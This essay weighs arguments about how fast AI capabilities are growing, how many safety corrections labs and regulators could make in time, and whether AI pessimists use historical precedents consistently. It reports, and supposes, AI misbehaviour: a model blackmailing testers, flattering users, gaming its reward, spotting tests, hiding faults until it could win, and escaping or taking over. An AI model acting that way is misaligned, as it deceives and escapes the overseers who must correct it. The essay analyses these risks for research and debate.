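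Nuclear weapons were among the clearest sudden jumps in the history of technology. Over about a thousand years, inventors raised the power of explosives from half that of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Yet optimists often cite nuclear weapons as a technology that people learned to live with. A jump in power does not by itself make a technology unmanageable, and it may have mattered more that the bomb had no aims of its own.

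How sudden a change looks depends on what one measures and which trend one compares it with. Grace could not show that the first atomic bombs were a clear improvement on ordinary explosives in terms of cost. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of a steady trend. But the size of warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and if other ships followed the same curve, it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

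Smooth progress on one measure can also produce a jump on another. Aeroplanes flew faster and farther year by year after 1903, but none crossed the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. Ships therefore held the record for the fastest crossing until the first non-stop flight, which was about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone could have predicted this jump by following the range and speed of aeroplanes, but not by following Atlantic crossings alone.

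An AI's power over people might grow in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system's odds of taking over are 1 to 1,000 and rise tenfold whenever its ability doubles. Its chance would be about 1% after one doubling and 91% after four. Gradualists would be right that ability had never jumped, but anyone judging the danger by the chance of a takeover would have seen almost no danger until the last few doublings.

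Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with changes in the pace of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those, such a change coincided with a jump. For example, physicists had long thought their theory ruled out superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, at temperatures above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found one that worked at around that limit, in 1987 another that worked above 90, and by 1988 the record was about 125. Grace had not checked the pattern closely, but if it holds, people who see AI jump once should expect faster progress afterwards.

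### How many corrections fit

Yudkowsky argues, against people who find gradual progress comforting, that a continuous process can still outrun every response. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an imaginary French official argues that France will have time to learn because German soldiers will not teleport into Paris but cross the border one battalion after another. Yudkowsky answers that the Mars Observer didn't teleport to Mars either, and NASA still lost it. France took about a decade to build its forts, and it surrendered about six weeks after the German attack. He treats speed as a separate difficulty from having only one try, and complains that critics hear "one try" as a claim that superintelligence would win instantly.

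He is right that continuity is not enough. But the fact that an army once moved faster than France could react does not show that AI will do the same. To judge that, one has to compare how fast AI improves with how fast people fix their mistakes.

If AI ability doubles every four months, and five doublings separate the first visible misbehaviour from the point after which nobody could recover from a failure, there are 20 months to correct faults. A laboratory that needs two months to study a fault, change its training and test the result can make ten corrections in that time, while a regulator that needs three years can make none. The figures in the table are illustrative, and each row after the first changes one assumption.

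| Assumption | Time available | Corrections by the laboratory | Corrections by the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months, 5 doublings | 20 months | 10 | 0 |
| Doubling every 8 months | 40 months | 20 | 1 |
| Doubling every 2 months | 10 months | 5 | 0 |
| 10 doublings before the point of no recovery | 40 months | 20 | 1 |
| Only 1 doubling before that point | 4 months | 2 | 0 |
| One new model covers 3 of the 5 doublings at once | 8 months | 4 | 0 |
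| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | 13 months | 6 | 0 |

The laboratory loses six corrections to a moderate jump, more than it loses when progress doubles in speed. Continuity therefore matters, but mainly because it leaves time for corrections. The most important number is probably the gap between the first visible misbehaviour and the point of no recovery, which nobody can measure. If a dangerous system hid its faults until late, that gap could be very short even if AI improved smoothly.

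Delay in recognising a problem also leaves less time for corrections. A laboratory that took six months to accept that the first misbehaviour was serious would lose three of its ten corrections. Faster procedures would allow more corrections. After the Flash Crash, American regulators approved pauses in trading within about five weeks, and at that pace they could respond 17 times in 20 months.

A correction also has to work. If each correction had an independent 20% chance of removing the fault for good, ten corrections would have about an 89% chance of success, and four would have about a 59% chance. If stronger systems go wrong in new ways, each correction on a weaker system might have only a 2% chance of lasting. Ten corrections would then have about an 18% chance of success. To get back to 89%, the laboratory would need about 110 corrections, which would take more than 18 years. A difference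 in kind can therefore cause a laboratory to fail even if it has time for ten corrections.

AI might also speed up safety work. If it halved both the doubling time and the laboratory's cycle, the laboratory would still make ten corrections, but in ten months instead of twenty. Regulators, courts and voters would gain little, because hearings and consultations would still take about as long as before.

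### How fast AI is improving

A doubling time of about four months is close to recent measurements of AI's skill at software work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success to the human time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an AI works.

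| Period | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | about 196 days |
| Since 2023 | about 131 days |
| Since 2024 | about 89 days |

These estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and suggest that progress has sped up. METR found that steady doubling fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. The tasks are mostly software problems with answers a computer can check, so the estimates are much weaker evidence about work where people don't agree on what success looks like.

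In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought very fast AI progress was possible in 2025 because companies were greatly scaling up their training. By August he judged that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

Then the horizon rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that she had expected about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. She did not take the 12 hours literally, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. Taken at face value, the rise equals about five months of growth at a four-month doubling time, so it put AI two and a half months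 ahead of trend. AI Impacts counted only jumps of ten years or more, which hardly any AI model could make because the whole series is seven years old. But two and a half months is longer than one correction cycle for the laboratory in the example.

By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its researchers built a harder set of tasks, some of them much longer and more open-ended, and published results on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

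METR also tried to measure the gap between two models directly in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned people either Opus 4.6 or a later Anthropic model, Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, chosen partly because success is easy to measure, but the task is closer to AI research than most benchmarks are.

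### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to expect faster progress is that AI has begun to do much of the work of improving AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November assessment of how far this had gone at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, though the true figure could be from about 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would stop the increase from continuing.

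Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together.

Part of the public evidence came from the research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Mowshowitz writes that, judging by released models alone, one could argue that AI had made a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. When he includes models that Anthropic had not released, he sees general acceleration. Progress that is continuous inside a company can therefore look sudden to the public, which is a problem for any government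 that waits for a public release before it reacts.

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes two conclusions that readers might draw from the findings. One is that AI will soon be able to do all AI research. The other is that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence, which people call an *intelligence explosion*. He made a large update towards the first and a moderate one towards the second, which requires each link in a loop to be strong enough:

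1. More capable AI does more research work.
2. More research work adds up to more total research effort, even if the supply of chips doesn't grow any faster.
3. More research effort produces more capable AI.

Davidson found the first link much stronger than he had thought. The evidence on the second link was mixed. Speed had doubled without faster compute growth, which rules out the view that extra research work achieves little without extra chips. But a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow progress later. He thought the third link was only a little stronger than before.

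A small change in the strength of the loop can greatly change how fast AI improves. Suppose one doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The doublings take 4, 3.2, 2.56 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 20 months, however many there are. Physical limits would eventually end this trend, but ability could have grown enormously by then. If each doubling instead took 20% more time than the one before, the first five alone would take about 30 months. Both curves are smooth, so we cannot tell from the absence of jumps so far which one AI is on.

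Davidson adds that even without an intelligence explosion, automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, and he thinks people could not handle that. If doubling times fell from four months to 1.3 to two months, the laboratory in the example would get three to five corrections unless it sped up too.

Others doubt that automated research would lead so directly to superintelligence. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed 2026) argues that automating research and development is not enough to produce it. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. In AI research, a system could become excellent at raising benchmark scores without becoming better at everything else.

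Recent evidence gives this worry some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work and that none, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Steady growth on an index therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do the work.

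### Institutions as a brake

Kapoor and colleagues expect human institutions to set the pace of AI's effects. They chart the debate on two axes, how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable AI and its effects, and they want to take both seriously. People who consider only AI's potential expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues place many AI executives in this group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics. People who consider only the obstacles tend to defend existing institutions as they are.

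Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs far faster, but clinical trials still take years, so cures will arrive more slowly than discoveries. They ask how trials could become faster without becoming less safe, a question that gets little scrutiny at either extreme. They also think open-ended research remains hard to automate. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. The team plans to repeat the test with better models.

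The calculation above treats growing ability as growing power, but people decide how much power to give an AI system, and they may do so slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that where mistakes could kill people, adoption trails invention by decades. Suppose AI became able to run a power grid within two years but operators took fifteen to trust it. The regulator with a three-year cycle could then make five corrections before AI controlled the grid.

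This argument is good for hospitals and power grids but weaker for other uses. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a yearly rate of eight times in early 2026. Revenue can grow very fast from a small base, and paying for a coding assistant does not give it control of anything dangerous. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with slow adoption everywhere.

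AI companies are also unusually quick to adopt AI. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI has already sped up the development of its successors, and this didn't require approval from any hospital board or grid operator. The agent incidents of 2026 happened during companies' own testing. Slow adoption of AI in the wider economy therefore protects people much better from ordinary AI accidents than from a misaligned system that escapes while its developer is using it for research.

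Slow institutions can also be dangerous, because the organisations that write safety rules change slowly too. A bank's reluctance to trust AI gives regulators more time, but regulators lose that time through their own reluctance to change. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is reassuring about the worst risks only if institutions are slow to hand over power and reasonably quick to correct mistakes.

### What gradual progress does to each dismissal

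The dismissals depend on sudden progress to very different degrees.

| Dismissal | If progress is continuous but fast | If progress is continuous and slow |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear survival is weak evidence | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Markets ignore the worst losses | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Regulators are too slow | Stands for rules written after the harm | Mostly collapses |
| There will be no warning | Weakens for incidents, stands for an agreed alarm | Collapses for incidents, stands for an agreed alarm |
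| There is only one try | Weakens for one system acting alone | Weakens further |
| Safe trials teach too little | Weakens, unless systems change in kind | Weakens further, with the same exception |

Eighty years without nuclear war are equally weak evidence about the yearly risk whether AI progress is sudden or gradual. Slower progress would help with one of the causes of nuclear restraint that AI lacks, because states would have more time to notice a rival's project and negotiate, but it would not make a finished model harder to copy.

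A company that cannot pay for a catastrophe has the same poor incentives whether AI progress is sudden or gradual. Gradual progress helps a little if it brings more near misses, because Weil's proposal depends on them.

The complaint that regulators can't keep up with AI is about speed, so showing that progress is continuous does little to answer it. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI's time horizon grows about a thousandfold in three years. If the best systems can now do a week's work, then at that rate they could do tasks of only two or three minutes three years ago. Officials who began drafting a rule then and finished it today would have been drafting it for almost a different technology. If the horizon doubled every three years instead, they would have little trouble keeping up, and the problem would be no worse for AI than it was for aircraft. As with drugs, requiring approval before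 release would help at either speed.

Gradual progress makes warning incidents much more likely. If weak systems misbehave before strong ones do, people will see failures they can survive, as they did in 2026. Anyone who claims that AI will do no visible harm before it does irreparable harm has to assume either a sudden jump in capability or a system that deliberately hides its faults. Yudkowsky's original claim, that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence, was different, and gradual progress strengthens it. A sudden leap might make headlines that everyone understood, but when each model is only slightly better than the last, a sceptic can always say that the latest one is not the alarm.

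The claim that there is only one try is partly true by definition, whatever the pace of progress, but the forecast attached to it does depend on pace. If AI improves continuously, rivals are likely to be close behind, and no single system is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage alone. Close rivals give less protection when progress is faster. A developer three months ahead has a system about 1.7 times as able as its rivals' if ability doubles every four months, but eight times as able if it doubles every month. Close rivals also don't protect against many AI systems acting together, which Carlsmith thought was harder to prevent.

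Gradualists' strongest argument is about transfer. If each system differs only a little from the one before, lessons from one are more likely to apply to the next. Christiano's hope that developers can keep training a system as it grows more capable depends on this. Small losses can still add up. If 95% of what researchers know about controlling one generation carried over to the next, about 60% would survive ten generations, unless they learned something new at each step. Continuous progress lets them learn along the way, and slow progress gives them more time to do it.

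A difference in kind could still undo this work, because a system's motives for good behaviour might change abruptly at the point where it could expect to win, even if its capabilities had grown gradually. None of the data series that METR and Epoch AI publish would reveal such a point, since they measure capabilities rather than motives. A laboratory that had made ten successful corrections would have learned a great deal about systems below that point, but would still have to guess how many of the lessons held above it.

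## Whether pessimists use history consistently

Pessimists doubt that lessons from weak AI systems will hold for a superintelligence, but they draw lessons about it from apes, spacecraft and arms treaties. Critics can fairly ask why human evolution should be a better guide to a company's next model than the company's last model is.

### The precedents that pessimists rely on

Human evolution matters most to their case. Natural selection favours genes that spread, but the human minds it produced do not aim at *inclusive genetic fitness*, an organism's success at spreading its genes, including through relatives. For example, people enjoy sex but use contraception. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* describes an offer in which you die now and something made from your atoms devotes itself to spreading your genes. Hardly anyone would accept. Yudkowsky and Soares compare selection with *gradient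 descent*, the procedure that trains today's AI by repeatedly nudging its parameters towards better scores. They expect gradient descent, too, to produce capable minds that want something other than what their makers trained them for.

They also use engineering failures as precedents. Besides the space probes and the Maginot Line, their book compares AI with nuclear reactors. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Soares used the record of computer security to suggest that aligning AI is nearly impossible at present.

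When they argue for a ban on superintelligence, however, they use history as encouragement. In the book's online supplement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* pairs its articles with precedents. The draft would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A new inspectorate would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The precedents include the IAEA and the body that inspects chemical weapons, as well as a naval treaty between the world wars that listed by name the ships to scrap. MIRI's *Summary* explains that, in a separate proposal, the institute modelled the main prohibition on Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a similar treaty, adds the conventions on biological and chemical weapons and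 the Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs.

The supplement even relies on the kind of reassuring precedent that optimists use, the absence of nuclear war. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, under the heading "This method has worked before", Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity has done "a pretty good job at managing nuclear proliferation" and that no large nuclear war has happened, although many experts predicted one. They cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing a ban by force, and say that another eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough".

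### One rule for good outcomes and another for bad ones

A critic can charge these pessimists with a double standard. If AI is too new for reassuring precedents to be informative, it is also too new for alarming ones. Someone who cites AI's newness to dismiss only the cases that turned out well will end up a pessimist whatever history contains.

Suppose, with invented figures, that ten past cases resemble AI equally closely, and that five went well and five badly. Each good case should halve the odds of catastrophe and each bad case should double them, so together they leave the odds unchanged. If someone sets aside only the good cases, the odds rise 32-fold, and a 10% chance of catastrophe becomes 78%.

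The charge of inconsistency is most serious when pessimists set aside evidence from AI itself. Today's models differ from a superintelligence in many ways, but so did the human ancestors they cite as a precedent, and the models are at least computer programs that companies train.

### *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) come close to accusing pessimists of using history inconsistently. They have a stake in the answer, since they founded Mechanize and acknowledge that critics accuse their work of endangering the world. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to ignore direct evidence in favour of a theoretical link between evolution and gradient descent. They argue that millions of people use AI every day, in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

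Yudkowsky and Soares think a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence about its aims, because its developers trained it until it acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could raise a similar doubt about anybody. They say a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. The comparison is weak, because we already know that very few coworkers are poisoners, whereas the dispute is about what AI systems are like inside.

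Their case is better when it comes to misbehaviour. The supplement lists six kinds, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in tests and ChatGPT's flattery of its users, and presents them as what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. But if misbehaviour supports the theory, good behaviour has to count against it, though not necessarily as much. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system with alien aims misbehaves in 2% of conversations and a well-aligned one in 0.1%. One bad conversation then multiplies the odds of alien aims by 20, while a good one lowers them by only about 2%, so it takes about 156 good conversations to cancel out a bad one. Pessimists can therefore reasonably give a single failure far more weight than a single success, but they cannot ignore the successes, because there are vastly more of them. This calculation would not apply to a system that behaved perfectly until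 it could win, but today's misbehaviour would not be evidence of such a system either.

Barnett and colleagues also say that all six behaviours are human rather than alien. In a reply to their essay, the LessWrong user S.K. objects that OpenAI's GPT-4o became obsessed with spirals and urged users to post about them, which few humans would do. S.K. adds that human drives would not be very reassuring anyway, since it was not easy to stop people from embracing Nazism. In the forum discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, one commenter argues that the danger doesn't require alien preferences, because any superintelligence that pursued something short of what people collectively value could be disastrous.

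Other commenters rejected the demand for data. They argued that some failures would appear only in very capable systems, so the case for expecting them has to be logical. That is legitimate, but someone who makes a purely logical case can't then cite history in support of it without defending the comparison.

### Evolution and gradient descent

The most detailed part of the Mechanize essay compares evolution with gradient descent. Natural selection can change only genes, which contain nothing that an organism learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the network that produces the behaviour. Barnett and colleagues liken evolution to training a program that then trains a network, so odd results should not be surprising. They think gradient descent is more like the way a brain learns. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest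 will almost certainly condemn it too. S.K. answers that societies have also condemned extramarital sex, with much less success.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that natural selection and gradient descent differ, but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that selection had to work through a genome of only about 750 megabytes, too small to store a complete guide to lying, so genes that built a genuine friend were a simple way to produce something that looked like a good friend. In their view, a model trained by gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can act friendly without being friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people say without being drunk. They also warn against loose biological comparisons, such as ranking a chatbot with insects or lizards.

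This hypothesis is reasonable, but it treats two parts of the precedent differently. It implies that human kindness should not reassure us, because it came from a feature of evolution that AI training lacks, and that human indifference to fitness should worry us, because it came from something the two processes share. The second claim needs more defence than it gets. An early essay by Yudkowsky, on the website Read the Sequences, suggests that selection missed its target partly because brains have had the idea of natural selection for less than two centuries. Our ancestors could hardly want something they could not conceive of. Today's models, however, learn from text in which people describe at length what they value. A model may still know what people value without valuing it, but its developers can at least try to direct it towards a concept it has already learned.

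Christiano prefers to compare AI development to deliberate breeding, which is a closer match than evolution because a breeder has an aim. The evidence from breeding is mixed. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir, Simplicia cites loyal dogs. Doomimir cites chickens that breeders selected for laying the most eggs in a shared coop. The chosen birds turned out to be bullies that made their neighbours lay fewer. Simplicia answers that a careful breeder could have foreseen this. Perhaps so, but an AI developer may not get a second attempt.

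Evolution shows that a selection process can produce a general intelligence whose aims differ from what the process selected for. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the pessimists have only one example of a general intelligence.

### When a failure counts and a success does not

Pessimists have a good answer to the charge of a double standard. If AI is harder than a precedent in every relevant way, failure in the easier case is a bad sign for AI, while success in the easier case may mean little. Someone who can't lift 40 kilograms can't lift 70, but someone who can lift 40 may or may not be able to lift 70.

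The answer justifies giving successes less weight, but not ignoring them. Suppose we know only that the most someone can lift is between 0 and 100 kilograms, with every value equally likely. The chance that they can lift 70 is 30%. If they try 40 and fail, that chance falls to zero, but if they succeed, it rises to 30/60, or 50%. The success would leave the chance unchanged only if we had already been sure they could lift 40.

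Real failures are also less conclusive than a failed lift, because bad luck or carelessness may have caused them. NASA lost the Mars Observer in 1993, but four years later it put a successor into orbit around Mars with spares of several of the original instruments. And a difference between two cases does not by itself make the second one harder. For example, a commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

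### Ways in which AI is easier

The defence depends on AI being harder in *every* relevant way, and that premise is false for the systems that exist today.

| What AI developers can do | Why past cases were harder | When the advantage fades |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the system's internals | Evolution could not look inside a brain, and NASA never recovered its probe | When people can read every number but cannot tell what the system is aiming at |
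| Rerun a test and change one detail | France could not fight 1940 twice | When the system recognises tests, or has no reason to act until it could win |
| Study one copy to learn about all | No two patients or soldiers are the same | When a hidden fault is in every copy and appears in all of them at once |
| Shape behaviour directly | Selection could act only through genes | When good behaviour in training does not come from good aims |

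Some of these advantages have already produced results. In Simplicia's favourite example, researchers trained a network on a kind of clock arithmetic, looked inside, and confirmed that it had learned a real method for doing the sums. She also notes that evolution gave hardly any feedback beyond which genes survived, while developers can choose every one of the billions of examples that show a system what to do. Doomimir replies that such training produces a system that seems good to its trainers.

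Doomimir and Simplicia disagree most deeply about how accurately training has to hit its target. Doomimir supposes that a survivable future requires developers to specify 100 *bits* of an AI's goals, where each bit halves the range of possibilities. If their methods supplied 10 bits, the chance of getting the other 90 right by luck would be about 1 in 10²⁷. If survival needed only 12 bits, the same methods would have a 1 in 4 chance of success. Simplicia suspects that the target is wide and that getting close would be very valuable. We can't determine how wide it is from history or from this arithmetic.

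These advantages affect each of the pessimists' alarming precedents. Evolution had no foresight and could not inspect or correct what it produced, so its task was not easier than the one AI developers face. The Mars Observer was easier in one way, because engineers understood the physics, but harder in another, because they could not rerun its eleven months in space. Neither precedent supports the claim that AI developers are bound to fail where others did.

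The defence works much better for a system that can tell when people are testing it and whose inner workings they cannot interpret. Rerunning tests would then teach researchers little, and inspection might not make up for that. S.K. defends the book on roughly these grounds. Pessimists need evidence about AI to show that stronger models will be like this before they can use the older failures in this way.

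### What a treaty precedent has to show

It takes less evidence to show that something is possible than to show that it is likely. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that rival states could never accept inspections of a technology they both want, and the NPT provides several. But one good outcome does little to show that AI will probably turn out safe. Pessimists can therefore cite arms control and still reject aviation as a reassuring precedent, provided they claim only that a ban is possible.

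Yudkowsky and Soares claim somewhat more, since they think stopping the race would be realistic if leaders understood the danger. By the standard they set for AI, the nuclear record is poor, because a ban as leaky as the NPT would fail. They concede that the NPT is leaky in a note to their draft treaty, and compare even one superintelligence to a mass exchange of thermonuclear weapons. Duration is also a problem, because a ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 45% chance of lasting eighty years.

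Yudkowsky and Soares answer that no leader wants to commit suicide. North Korea broke the rules to get nuclear weapons but has not used them. On this reasoning, building a superintelligence is more like using a nuclear weapon, which no state has done since 1945, than owning one. The comparison holds only if leaders believe that building the system would kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a government might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone.

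Shulman (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), considered the wartime calculation that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. He concluded that the record reveals little about whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a global catastrophe. Since the physicists found no danger, nobody had to choose. Shulman, who worries about AI, thus rejects a reassuring precedent for a good reason unrelated to novelty, but the same reason weakens the pessimists' hopes for a treaty. The biological weapons convention is more discouraging, because the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. That convention had no inspectors, though, so its failure supports the pessimists' insistence on verification as well as their critics' doubts.

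A treaty may be worth attempting even if it will probably fail. Suppose a ban had a 20% chance of holding and would remove the whole risk if it did. The attempt would then cut the risk by ten percentage points for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, but by only 0.2 points for someone who puts it at 1%. People would also lose many benefits of AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcement might require military action or even war. A weak precedent may therefore be enough for people who already fear extinction, while anyone else will need good evidence that a ban would hold.

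### What pessimists would have to say in advance

Critics often ask pessimists for a date by which they would admit they were wrong. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* asks this of Yudkowsky, comparing him with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who forecast mass famines that did not come. But Yudkowsky's main claim is about what will happen if somebody builds a superintelligence, so years without disaster before then do not refute it. Choosing one failed forecaster as the precedent is also at least as selective as the pessimists' own use of history.

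In 2017 Yudkowsky accepted a bet with a deadline. The economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not wiped out humanity by 2030. A bet like this tests a forecast, but not whether evolution or a lost space probe was a good reason for the forecast.

Predictions also have to go beyond what researchers already knew. Some people credit MIRI with foreseeing that AI systems would exploit loopholes in their training. A commenter on the Mechanize essay pointed out that researchers reported such behaviour in 1998, before MIRI existed. They had rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but hadn't penalised it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

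To make their use of history checkable, pessimists would have to commit themselves on four points before they know the answers.

1. *How they choose cases.* They should list cases by their likeness to AI, not by how they ended. The writer of *Will the world’s elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* made a start by asking readers, on behalf of MIRI's research, which events resemble AI risk. The suggestions included nuclear weapons, climate change, gene splicing, CFCs and the 2008 financial crisis, which are a mixture of successes and failures.
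2. *What each difference does.* For every difference between AI and a precedent, they should say whether it makes AI harder or easier, and at what level of ability that changes.
3. *What the opposite outcome would have meant.* If the NPT had collapsed in the 1970s, would they have given up on a treaty for AI? If not, its survival should not encourage them much.
4. *Which results from AI would change their minds, and by how much.* This is the hardest point, because they expect the decisive evidence to come too late.

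Pessimists could still make predictions about intermediate systems. One who thinks that inspection will fail as AI improves could predict that, with each new generation of models, auditors will find a smaller share of the faults their colleagues deliberately hide. The pessimist could promise to halve their estimate of the odds of catastrophe if auditors still find nine in ten after four more generations, but would have to explain in advance why that result shouldn't be dismissed as one more success in an easier case.
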